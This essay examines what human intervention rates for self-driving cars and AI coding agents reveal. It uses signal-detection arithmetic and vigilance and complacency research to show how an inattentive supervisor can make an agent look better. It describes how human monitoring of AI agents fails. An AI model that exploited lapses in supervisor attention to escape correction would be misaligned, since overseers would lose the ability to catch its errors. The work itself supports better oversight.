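# What human intervention rates reveal about the supervisor as well as the AI agent

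## What is an intervention, and who decides that one happens?

An intervention rate is the number of times a person stops, corrects or overrules an automated system, divided by the amount of work that person watched the system do. Companies that test self-driving cars have published such rates for years, and developers of AI agents (programs that take actions by themselves, such as running code or sending messages) have recently begun to do the same. An intervention is counted only if somebody notices trouble and chooses to act, so the rate depends on the supervisor as well as the system. People commonly read a falling rate as good news about the machine, and it may be, but it can also result from a change in the supervisor.

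The practice of supervising automated systems comes from factories and cockpits. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the person who works with an automatic machine as its supervisor and splits the job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. A supervisor has to notice and diagnose a problem before they can intervene sensibly. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote that automation leaves its operator with two kinds of task, "to monitor" and "to take over".

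### One entry in a log

A car under test is driving itself down a city street with a person in the driver's seat. A van ahead has stopped to unload. As the car edges out to pass it, the person sees a cyclist coming up on the left and takes the wheel. The car switches from autonomous mode to manual control, which engineers and regulators call a disengagement, and the company logs it.

Three parties contributed to that entry. The car is the agent, the system that does the work, and it made the manoeuvre. The person in the seat is the supervisor, who watches an agent at work and can stop, correct or overrule it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses these tests, calls this person a test driver. Its *Order to Adopt*, the text of its 2026 rules, defines a test driver as a person in the driver's seat who monitors the road, supervises the vehicle and its automated system,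 and can take over immediately. The operating company runs the agent, employs or equips the supervisor and sets the rules for stepping in.

The supervisor adds a judgement about something that has not happened yet. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), a study of how air traffic controllers might oversee aircraft that choose their own routes, distinguishes anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is a departure from the expected in the process itself. An exception is a judgement that whoever is handling the process is handling it badly, or soon will be. On the city street, the cyclist is the anomaly, and the test driver takes the wheel because of an exception, the belief that the car will not deal with the cyclist. A supervisor who waits collects more evidence and judges more accurately, but meanwhile the situation may become hard or impossible to rescue. Two competent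 drivers who balance accuracy against the risk of waiting differently will produce different logs for the same car.

The operating company influences the entry before the drive by telling its test drivers how cautious to be, and afterwards by deciding what sort of event the entry describes and whether the event belongs in a published total. California's former reporting rule, California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, left companies room for judgment. It covered switches to manual control after a detected failure of the technology, or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. In the case of the cyclist, whether safe operation required this depends on what the car was about to do, which the company had to judge when it compiled its report.

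Companies also had to state who or what had initiated each disengagement, such as a passenger, a remote operator or the technology itself. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed drivers who use Tesla's driver-assistance systems, and they described cars switching the automation off after detecting that the driver was inattentive. No supervisor intervened in those cases, so "disengagement" and "intervention" are not interchangeable.

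An intervention is any act by which a supervisor stops, corrects, refuses or takes over from the agent. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a car that parks itself. The driver can stop it until a group of small children has passed, take the controls to keep it off the soil around a tree, or have it change direction a little sooner this once. When a system makes decisions instead of movements, the person can reject a decision or change it for the case at hand. Herrmann insists that an intervention is temporary and that the automatic process resumes afterwards, whereas a lasting change to the system is reconfiguration. A developer who refuses the same command ten times has therefore intervened ten times. If the developer instead changes the agent's settings to forbid the command, the count stops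 rising even though the developer has at least as much control as before.

Even with the definition settled, somebody has to choose a unit. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded people doing web tasks, such as shopping and looking up information, alongside an agent that operated the browser. They treat an unbroken stretch of steps under human control as one intervention event, and they compute two different measures from the same recordings:

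- intervention frequency = intervention events ÷ all steps, human and agent
- intervention intensity = human steps ÷ agent steps

A supervisor who takes over once to fill in a long form adds one event and many human steps, while one who repeatedly takes over for a single click adds an event with each click. Someone who pauses the agent, checks on it and lets it continue adds to neither measure because they took no step, though many people would call that intervening.

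### Approving, watching and reviewing

A test driver watches a moving car and grabs the wheel when worried. Other supervisors intervene earlier or later, and the timing determines what a log can contain.

Under approval, the agent asks for permission before an action. For example, a coding agent shows the developer a command and waits for a yes or no before running it. This request is an approval prompt, and a refusal is an intervention. Every prompt gets an answer, so the log includes both approvals and refusals, and the natural rate is refusals divided by prompts. A company that counted every prompt as an intervention would get a far larger total, which would mainly measure how often the agent asks.

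When a person supervises by watching, the agent continues until someone stops it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent Claude Code, treats this as a distinct supervision style, in which users let the agent run and interrupt when something needs redirecting. The log records interruptions or takeovers, which companies count per mile, session or conversation turn. It records nothing the rest of the time, so an hour in which the supervisor watched closely and saw no reason to act looks the same as an hour in which the supervisor was looking at a phone.

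Under review, a person inspects the agent's finished work and accepts it, sends it back or undoes it. The intervention count is the number of pieces of work the person rejects or corrects. Some of these may be counted days later, and some may never be logged, because a developer who finds a small mistake in finished code can simply fix it. For some actions, such as a lane change, review comes too late to prevent anything.

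Aviation researchers have long used the term "management by consent" for approval in advance, and "management by exception" for automation that acts on its own while people step in only where needed. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of airline pilots, found that pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason, but shifted towards exception when time pressure and workload were high. A list of levels of control that Dekker and Woods reprint from earlier work includes gradations between the two styles. At one level the machine acts only if the person approves, at another it acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time, and at another it acts first and informs the person afterwards.

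Working systems mix these styles. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build software agents, describes approval before execution, review after it, and escalation triggers as common patterns. A trigger lets the agent run alone until it meets a warning sign such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, so a threshold in the software determines when the supervisor is consulted at all. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for governing robots while they operate, offers five modes, from confirmation before each action to inspection afterwards, and its log is meant to record each intervention and the reason for it.

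A change in supervision style can look like a change in the agent, because different styles count different kinds of intervention. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats taking control, correcting, auditing and approving as separate human roles in training and running robots. It points out that takeovers can fall while total oversight grows, because people are putting more effort into the other three roles. If a company moves its staff from watching to reviewing, takeovers will drop that day even if the agent makes the same mistakes as before.

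The supervisor seldom has a free choice among these styles. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves it to deployers, the organisations that put agents to work, to choose a mix of approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review that suits the risk, while AI developers build the interfaces that make each possible. For a coding agent, the deployer's role can be split, since the vendor sets a default and the user's employer may override it. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes modes that differ in what the agent may do without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that on several subscription plans an automated check would by default replace the prompt to the user, who then has no prompt to refuse.

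### Four outcomes, two of them in the log

Whatever the style, each action by the agent is either sound or wrong, and the supervisor either steps in or does not.

| | Supervisor steps in | Nobody steps in |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's action is wrong or dangerous** | Error caught | Escaped error |
| **Agent's action is sound** | Needless intervention | Sound action left alone |

The rows describe the agent, whose error rate is the share of its actions that are wrong or dangerous, whether or not anyone notices. The columns describe the supervisor, whose catch rate is the share of the agent's errors where he or she steps in. An escaped error is one where nobody steps in, and a needless intervention is one made when the agent's action was sound.

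The table is the one used in signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells a signal from background noise. A caught error is a hit, an error that gets through is a miss and a needless intervention is a false alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same categories for language models that act as overseers, accepting or rejecting recommendations. An overseer that distrusts everything will reject some bad recommendations by accident, so the experimenters also recorded whether each correct rejection named the actual fault. Human interventions call for the same caution, because a nervous test driver who takes the wheel at every junction will sooner or later do so when the car was about to go wrong.

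An experimenter who knows which recommendations are bad can fill in all four cells, but an operating company usually has entries only for the left-hand column. The company can see an escaped error if it causes a crash or a broken program, or if somebody finds it later. Otherwise the error looks the same as a sound action left alone. Approval logs are a partial exception because they record every command the supervisor let through, and an auditor with enough time could check those commands.

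The two left-hand cells are also hard to tell apart. Once the test driver has taken the wheel, nobody will see what the car would have done about the cyclist. The intervention was unnecessary if the car had already detected the cyclist and was about to brake, and otherwise the driver caught an error, but the log entry is the same either way. Engineers can estimate what would have happened by rebuilding the scene in a simulator and letting the software drive on, but this takes effort, and a bare count of disengagements doesn't include that analysis.

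Knowing why a supervisor intervened does not always settle whether the intervention was needed, either. Guo and colleagues found that people stepped in to correct mistakes, but also to state a preference they had left out of the instructions, to get past a page element the agent could not operate, and to prevent an error they remembered from an earlier attempt. The drivers Nordhoff studied switched off the automation when they expected it to fail, but also because a passenger was uneasy, another motorist was getting angry, or they enjoyed driving. Anthropic lists users who interrupted because the agent was slow, they already had the help they needed, or they had changed their minds about the task. Many of these are good reasons to step in, and calling an intervention "needless" means only that the agent had made no error. We can learn little about either near-collisions or drivers' wishes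 to drive the last mile by hand from a count that combines them.

### From count to score

Self-driving cars gave the intervention count its public role. California required companies testing there to report their disengagements and autonomous miles every year until 2026, when the DMV dropped the requirement because, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Anyone could use the reports to compare companies by miles per disengagement, and the companies used the numbers too. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) presented a lower rate of safety-related disengagements as a marked improvement in the company's technology and credited its work on software and hardware.

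Software agents don't drive miles, so their makers needed another denominator for intervention rates. Anthropic used the session, and reported that its own staff were intervening less often per session while Claude Code succeeded more often at their hardest tasks. Miles vary in difficulty, since an empty motorway is easier to drive than a crowded street, but they are all the same length. Sessions also vary in length, from a one-line edit to an afternoon's work, so interventions per session can fall simply because people have started to open more and shorter sessions.

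## Why can the same intervention rate come from a good agent or an inattentive supervisor?

Even if every session were the same length and every task equally hard, a company could halve its intervention rate without changing its agent.

### Building the formula

A hypothetical agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 50 wrong, so its error rate, p, is 5%. The supervisor steps in at 40 of the 50 errors, so the catch rate, h, is 80% and 10 errors escape. The supervisor also stops an average of 9.5 of the 950 correct actions, so the needless-intervention rate, f, is 1%. The log therefore holds an average of 40 + 9.5 = 49.5 interventions.

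The general formula follows the same steps. A share p of all actions is wrong, and the supervisor stops a share h of those, which gives p × h. The remaining share, 1 − p, is sound, and the supervisor stops a share f of those, which gives (1 − p) × f. Every intervention falls into one of these groups, so the intervention rate, r, is

r = p × h + (1 − p) × f

and the rate of escaped errors is p × (1 − h).

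Since f is a share of the sound actions, which usually far outnumber the errors, even a small f can account for a large share of the interventions. The 1% in the example accounts for nearly a fifth of them. The formula also assumes one decision per action, as when a supervisor approves an agent's commands one by one. Driving doesn't divide into separate actions this way, so p becomes dangerous errors per mile, and the second term becomes needless takeovers per mile.

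Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A positive result corresponds to an intervention, the test's detection rate to h, and its false-positive rate to f. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) solves the equation for the true rate: p = (r − f) ÷ (h − f). In the paper's example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected people, so the corrected estimate is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

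The correction works only because somebody had checked the rapid test against a better one. Without such a check, there are three unknowns and one piece of information, as Lewis and Torgerson (2012) point out in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. A company with only a count of interventions has the same problem, because it knows r but not p, h or f. The count rules out some combinations, since r must lie between f and h, but this limit is weak. For example, if a company logs 25 interventions per 1,000 actions and knows that its supervisors stop less than 2.5% of sound actions, it can conclude only that they catch more than 2.5% of the errors.

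### Half the interventions, for two different reasons

The table compares the 1,000 actions above with cases where the agent, the supervisor, and then both are different. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | p | h | f | Errors caught | Needless interventions | All interventions | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% | 80% | 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 10 |
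| Better agent | 2% | 80% | 1% | 16 | 9.8 | 25.8 | 4 |
| Laxer supervisor | 5% | 40% | 0.6% | 20 | 5.7 | 25.7 | 30 |
| Both change | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 5 | 4.95 | 9.95 | 5 |

The better agent and the laxer supervisor produce almost the same intervention count, and no company could tell 25.8 from 25.7 in practice. But the better agent's supervisor lets 4 errors through, while the laxer supervisor lets through 30, three times as many as before the rate appeared to improve.

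The laxer supervisor also stops fewer sound actions, because h and f tend to move together. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a 2026 paper, models a checker who sees noisy evidence about each piece of work and rejects it when the evidence of a fault passes a threshold. With more inspection steps or more skill, the checker gets clearer evidence and misses fewer faults at the same false-alarm rate. The model holds that rate fixed because a checker could otherwise miss nothing by rejecting everything. A supervisor can therefore intervene less often by inspecting less, which reduces h, or by requiring stronger evidence of a fault, which reduces both h and f. The laxer supervisor in the table does some of each.

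Reviewing the interventions themselves does not settle the question either. With the better agent, 16 of the 25.8 interventions were needed (62%), compared with 20 of 25.7 (78%) with the laxer supervisor. An engineer who saw only the interventions might conclude that the lax supervisor was the more attentive one. The better agent makes fewer errors, so false alarms make up a larger share of the interventions on it. Lewis and Torgerson describe the same effect in cattle testing. In a herd where about 1% of animals have tuberculosis, they calculate, an animal that tests positive on a blood test has only a 20% chance of being infected, although the test detects 91% of infections and clears 96.5% of healthy animals.

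In the last row, the agent makes a fifth as many errors and the supervisor steps in a fifth as often, so a company would be right to report a fivefold improvement in its agent. But escaped errors only halve, from 10 to 5, because the supervisor now catches half of the errors instead of four-fifths. Anyone exposed to the agent's mistakes should care about that smaller improvement. The two fivefold falls match partly by luck, since interventions fell fivefold only because caught errors fell eightfold and needless interventions fell by about half.

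### How the changes multiply

If needless interventions are rare enough to ignore, the formula shrinks to r = p × h, and proportional changes multiply:

new r ÷ old r = (new p ÷ old p) × (new h ÷ old h)

In the last row of the table, the error rate falls to a fifth of its original value and the catch rate to five-eighths, so caught errors fall to an eighth. Crediting the agent with the whole eightfold fall would overstate its improvement by a factor of 1.6. Modest changes also compound, so if errors and the catch rate each fall by 20%, interventions fall by 36%.

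Halving either the agent's error rate (p) or the supervisor's catch rate (h) halves the number of interventions. But from the baseline, halving p cuts escaped errors from 10 to 5, while halving h raises them to 30.

Needless interventions are often too common to ignore. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021), an analysis of self-driving test reports, attributes more than 80% of disengagements to test drivers who felt uncomfortable or took over as a precaution. Some of those drivers were surely right to worry, so the 80% includes some necessary interventions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, cite Waymo simulations in which about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision had the driver done nothing. The rest were not necessarily needless, since a car can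 drive badly without hitting anything. Among the reasons Anthropic listed for interrupting Claude Code, supplying missing technical context or corrections accounted for 32% of interruptions and a slow, hanging or excessive agent for 17%.

Where needless interventions are common, they keep the rate up even when the agent rarely errs. Rearranging the formula gives r = f + p × (h − f), so an agent that never erred would still have an intervention rate of f, or 10 per 1,000 actions at the baseline. The raw rate therefore understates progress. The better agent in the table made 60% fewer errors, but interventions fell by only 48%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same supervisor would catch 0.8 errors per 1,000 actions and stop about 10 sound ones. Further improvement in the agent would hardly change the number of interventions, which would mostly reflect the supervisor's caution.

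### When the count moves the wrong way

The intervention rate can rise while the agent improves if supervisors also become more cautious. Suppose the baseline company, worried by an accident elsewhere, tells its supervisors to watch closely and step in when in doubt, while an update reduces the agent's error rate from 5% to 4%. The supervisors' catch rate rises to 95%, and the share of sound actions they needlessly stop rises to 3%. Per 1,000 actions, they now catch 38 errors and stop 28.8 sound actions, so interventions rise by about a third, from 49.5 to 66.8, while escaped errors fall from 10 to 2. Someone who saw only the intervention rate could conclude that safety had declined.

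The opposite case is more dangerous. An update might raise the agent's error rate to 8% while supervisors, used to a dependable agent, catch only 30% of errors and needlessly stop 0.5% of sound actions. They would then intervene 28.6 times per 1,000 actions, 42% less often than at baseline, but miss 56 errors instead of 10.

A low disengagement rate in road tests could come from a good car or an inattentive driver. Bloomfield and colleagues note that disengagements may become rarer as drivers come to trust a car, even if its software has not changed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adds that a downward trend over many updates does not mean every update was an improvement. If the latest version, the one on the road, had a much higher failure rate, a forecast based on the trend would not reflect this until failures began to occur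 sooner than predicted. The paper concludes that treating the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it gives companies a reason to improve the rate instead of the car.

### Harder tasks

An agent's error rate varies from task to task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the time a human expert would need for the task (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test of AI assistants, ran eight models on 120 tasks and found that success fell by 43 percentage points between the shortest and the longest tasks in each family. The paper notes that this association does not prove that length causes failure.

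Longer tasks also raise the number of interventions per session, even if the error rate per action stays the same. At the baseline, a session of 20 actions has about one intervention and a session of 100 has about five.

A better agent can have a higher intervention rate if it is given harder work. Suppose the old agent errs on 2% of easy actions and 20% of hard ones, and the new agent on 1% and 12%. Users who trust the new agent give it more hard work, so the share of hard actions rises from 10% to 40%. The overall error rate then rises from 3.8% to 5.4%, and with the baseline supervisor, interventions rise from 40 to about 53 per 1,000 actions. The increase in interventions reflects a real increase in errors, and more errors now go uncaught, but it is a poor measure of the agent's ability because the work also became harder.

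Users of coding agents have been requesting longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) estimated how long each request to OpenAI's coding agent Codex would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request worth eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Within a session, the opening request was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, so a shift towards long conversations with many small follow-ups could by itself lower interventions per turn.

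Harder tasks can also change how people supervise. Anthropic found that people interrupted Claude Code more often on complex tasks. Across its wider customer traffic, however, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A harder task may therefore raise p while lowering h, and these changes push the intervention count in opposite directions.

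Waymo's distance per disengagement in California fell from 29,900 miles in 2020 to about 8,000 in 2021, according to IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022), which attributed the drop to much more testing in San Francisco, with its dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo attributed it to a new vehicle, as the commentator Brad Templeton noted in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*. Templeton added that because the vehicle and the streets changed together, nobody outside the company could measure how much harder San Francisco was.

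### Do the same supervisors make the rate a fair ranking?

Defenders of the raw rate can concede all this and still make a good case. A company that compares two versions of its agent doesn't need to know h or f, they can argue, as long as both are the same for each version. The supervisors' habits then affect both counts equally, and the agent with fewer interventions is the better one. The formula bears this out. For agents A and B with the same h and f,

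r(A) − r(B) = (p(A) − p(B)) × (h − f)

Intervention rates rank agents in the correct order as long as supervisors are more likely to stop a wrong action than a sound one. Waymo (2019) could have used this argument when it reported that its rate had halved from 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2017 to 0.09 in 2018, while its California mileage more than tripled.

Even with the same supervisors, the assumption holds only if they catch the same share of each agent's errors and stop the same share of each agent's sound actions. The tasks must also be equally hard, or the ranking will partly reflect task difficulty. Everyone must count interventions the same way, and there must be enough interventions that chance doesn't decide the order.

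The requirement of an equal catch rate is the hardest to meet, because the catch rate h describes a supervisor paired with a particular agent. Lewis and Torgerson make the same point about medical tests, whose accuracy changes with the population tested. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that two agents with the same accuracy can fail differently, one predictably on certain tasks and the other at random. A supervisor can learn where to look for the predictable agent's errors. An update that fixes an agent's obvious errors but not its subtle ones will lower h even if the supervisor stays just as alert. The supervisor may also become less alert, since people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rare. Zhao and colleagues expect both effects in road tests, where a better car probably makes its driver less able to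 step in when needed.

The amount of human work an agent needs is an unreliable guide to its accuracy for similar reasons. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Comparisons between companies meet even fewer of the conditions. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Cruise, a Waymo competitor, did all its California testing in San Francisco, whereas Waymo moved much of its testing there only later. Templeton was willing to presume that Cruise had kept its method of counting from one year to the next, but not that Cruise and Waymo counted alike. Chance also affects the figures. AutoX led the 2021 table with 50,100 miles per disengagement, but IDTechEx pointed out that it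 had reported only one disengagement in 50,100 miles. A second would have halved its score. Cruise's figure of 41,700 miles per disengagement was based on 876,000 miles.

If needless interventions are negligible, a lower intervention rate still points to a better agent as long as the catch rate has fallen by a smaller factor. If the catch rate of Waymo's drivers had dropped from 80% to 70%, its halved intervention rate would mean that errors fell by about 43%, instead of the 50% implied by a constant catch rate. If the catch rate had dropped from 80% to 40%, the halving would be no evidence of a better car.

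## How does a supervisor's attention change when the agent rarely fails?

A supervisor's catch rate can fall from 80% to 40% without anyone deciding to relax. To catch an error, a supervisor has to be watching at the right moment, notice that something is off, judge that the agent won't deal with it, and act in time. Someone who succeeds at each step 90% of the time will catch only about two-thirds of errors. Every step can get harder when the agent does most of the work and rarely fails, and psychologists have been measuring the resulting drop in performance since the 1940s.

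### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay for hours at a time, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to *Workload Transition*, a book on how crews cope with sudden changes in their work. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

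Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in their review, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. A pointer moved in regular steps like a clock hand, and the watcher had to report its occasional double jumps. In Mackworth's 1948 paper, people on a two-hour watch caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half hour and between 72% and 74% in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events over time the vigilance decrement.

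Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline in attention. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of 75 years of this research, reports that a half-hour break, an interrupting telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive, as an operating company might after a supervisor misses an error, had no effect.

Watching a car drive itself resembles Mackworth's task, since the hazards are rare and arrive without warning. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether attention fades in the same way in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). They put 22 young adults in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. The car could not tell whether a vehicle stopped at an intersection was in a dangerous position, so the participants had to watch for dangerously stopped vehicles and press a button on the steering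 wheel when they saw one. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to the press release *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly and described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

The same researchers then ran a similar test with 60 licensed drivers. Rice University (2019), in *Warning: automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers*, reported that accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, drivers detected at best about 88% of the hazards. These drivers knew what to look for and only had to press a button. A test driver on a public road has to recognise a failure without knowing what kind to expect and then take control of a moving car, although the fear of a real crash may help keep them alert.

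A company that lengthened its test drivers' shifts could therefore see its intervention rate drop for that reason alone.

Researchers still disagree about what changes in the watcher. People may become worse at telling a signal from an ordinary movement, start to demand stronger evidence before reporting a signal, or stop paying attention for stretches. Either of the last two changes would also reduce false alarms.

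Most early studies pointed to stricter standards of evidence. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found that in the large majority of them people had also become worse at telling signals from non-signals. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks are so easy that watchers hardly ever raise a false alarm. If false alarms cannot fall any further, a stricter standard only produces more missed signals, which looks like a loss of discrimination. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a more recent experiment that separated stricter standards, loss of discrimination and lapses of attention, and found all three. Later work with the same method found only stricter standards and lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate think it is unwarranted to rule out a loss of discrimination in every setting. The two best-supported changes, stricter standards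 and lapses of attention, also reduce false alarms, which lowers an operating company's intervention count still further.

### A dependable machine and a second task

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had nothing else to do, a developer supervising a coding agent often does other work at the same time, such as answering email. People who divide their attention this way are prone to automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants.

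*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how complacency harms performance. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They kept a target aligned and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched for engine malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

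After about 20 minutes, the people with the unchanging routine were much worse at catching its failures. On average they caught about 33%, against 82% for the people whose routine kept switching. In a second experiment, participants had only the engine display to watch, and they caught failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability. The unchanging condition included a routine that was often wrong, so supervisors can stop checking even an unreliable machine. It may be enough that the machine behaves the same way for a while.

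Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies that followed and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe eye-tracking studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked at the automated display less than others did. Moving that display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem. Merritt and colleagues add that it may be rational to focus on the manual task when the machine is reliable, so infrequent checking does not by itself prove complacency.

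A supervisor with no second task may start thinking about something else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment in which pilots flew a simulated approach to landing and answered questions about what was on their minds. With more automation and nothing to operate, they spent more time thinking about unrelated things instead of planning the rest of the flight.

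Long gaps between decisions also slow people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its significant actions followed a rule. The actions came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer gaps, people took longer to respond and their eyes explored the display less. Gaps between disengagements in road testing can be much longer. At the rate Waymo reported for 2018, its California test drivers covered about 11,000 miles per disengagement, which is more than 400 hours at 25 miles an hour.

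A supervisor's first experience of a system can also keep shaping their trust after the system's accuracy changes. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) asked 80 people online to decide whether images contained more orange or more blue, with advice from an automated assistant. Over 300 images, the assistant's accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, and participants learned the right answer after every image. Their stated trust did not follow these changes. Those who started with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, and their own results depended more on how accurate it was at the time.

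If supervisors behave like this, people who learned their habits on a good version of an agent may keep relying on a worse one. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because the colours were split 51 to 49, which made the task so hard that participants could barely judge the answer themselves. They therefore lost less by following poor advice than someone able to check it would have.

### Rare errors

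People also miss things because they do not expect to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They had 12 people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of an airport baggage screener's job. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

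The table shows what would happen if a supervisor missed an agent's errors at the same rates.

| Agent's error rate | Share of errors missed | Errors caught per 1,000 actions | Errors escaped per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 7 | 3 |

When the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, errors fall tenfold. Caught errors fall twelvefold, because the supervisor also catches a smaller share of errors, while missed errors fall only about fivefold. A company that counted caught errors would overstate its agent's improvement by a factor of 1.2. That is small next to the improvement, but the distortion always makes the agent look better than it is, and it adds to any effect that time and competing tasks have on the catch rate.

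Needless interventions can hide a change in the supervisor's attention. If the supervisor stops 1% of sound actions when the error rate is 10%, the log holds 93 interventions per 1,000 actions. When errors later become rarer, the supervisor would have to stop less than 0.25% of sound actions for total interventions to fall by a larger proportion than errors.

Needless interventions seem to fall as errors become rare. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, who showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied between 2% and 36%. When larger disks were rarer, people became more reluctant to report them, so they detected a smaller share and also raised fewer false alarms.

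Wolfe and colleagues reached the same diagnosis in 2007, in a longer series of search experiments. They tried several ways of making people less reluctant to report a target, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit carried over into periods when targets were rare.

A similar adjustment may explain part of the decline over a watch. Craig, as summarised by Klein and Feltmate, argued in 1978 that people start out expecting too many targets and gradually lower their rate of reports until it matches the true frequency. He found strong support for this in 30 published studies. A supervisor who is new to an agent could likewise step in often at first and less often after learning how rarely it makes mistakes.

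Some of the misses in these search experiments may have been hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suggested that people who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row begin to press the key before they have finished looking. When they let participants correct their previous answer, most of the rarity effect disappeared. In response, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) tested harder images modelled on baggage X-rays, and people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

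At an approval prompt, a developer may approve a harmful command by reflex after approving fifty harmless ones, or may read it and see nothing wrong with it. An undo button would help in the first case but not the second.

### Eyes on the road

Some supervisors look straight at a problem and still do nothing. In the test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its speed almost perfectly for about half an hour. The automation then failed to respond to an obstacle in the lane, either a stationary car or a large bag, and 21 drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on it.

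The drivers crashed even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise it. The car's reminders had also kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. In Dekker and Woods's terms, the drivers had seen the anomaly but had not judged that the car was mishandling it.

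This limits what a company can learn by checking where its supervisors look. A driver-facing camera would detect a test driver looking away from the road, as the driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was, but it would not have flagged any of the 21 drivers who crashed on the test track.

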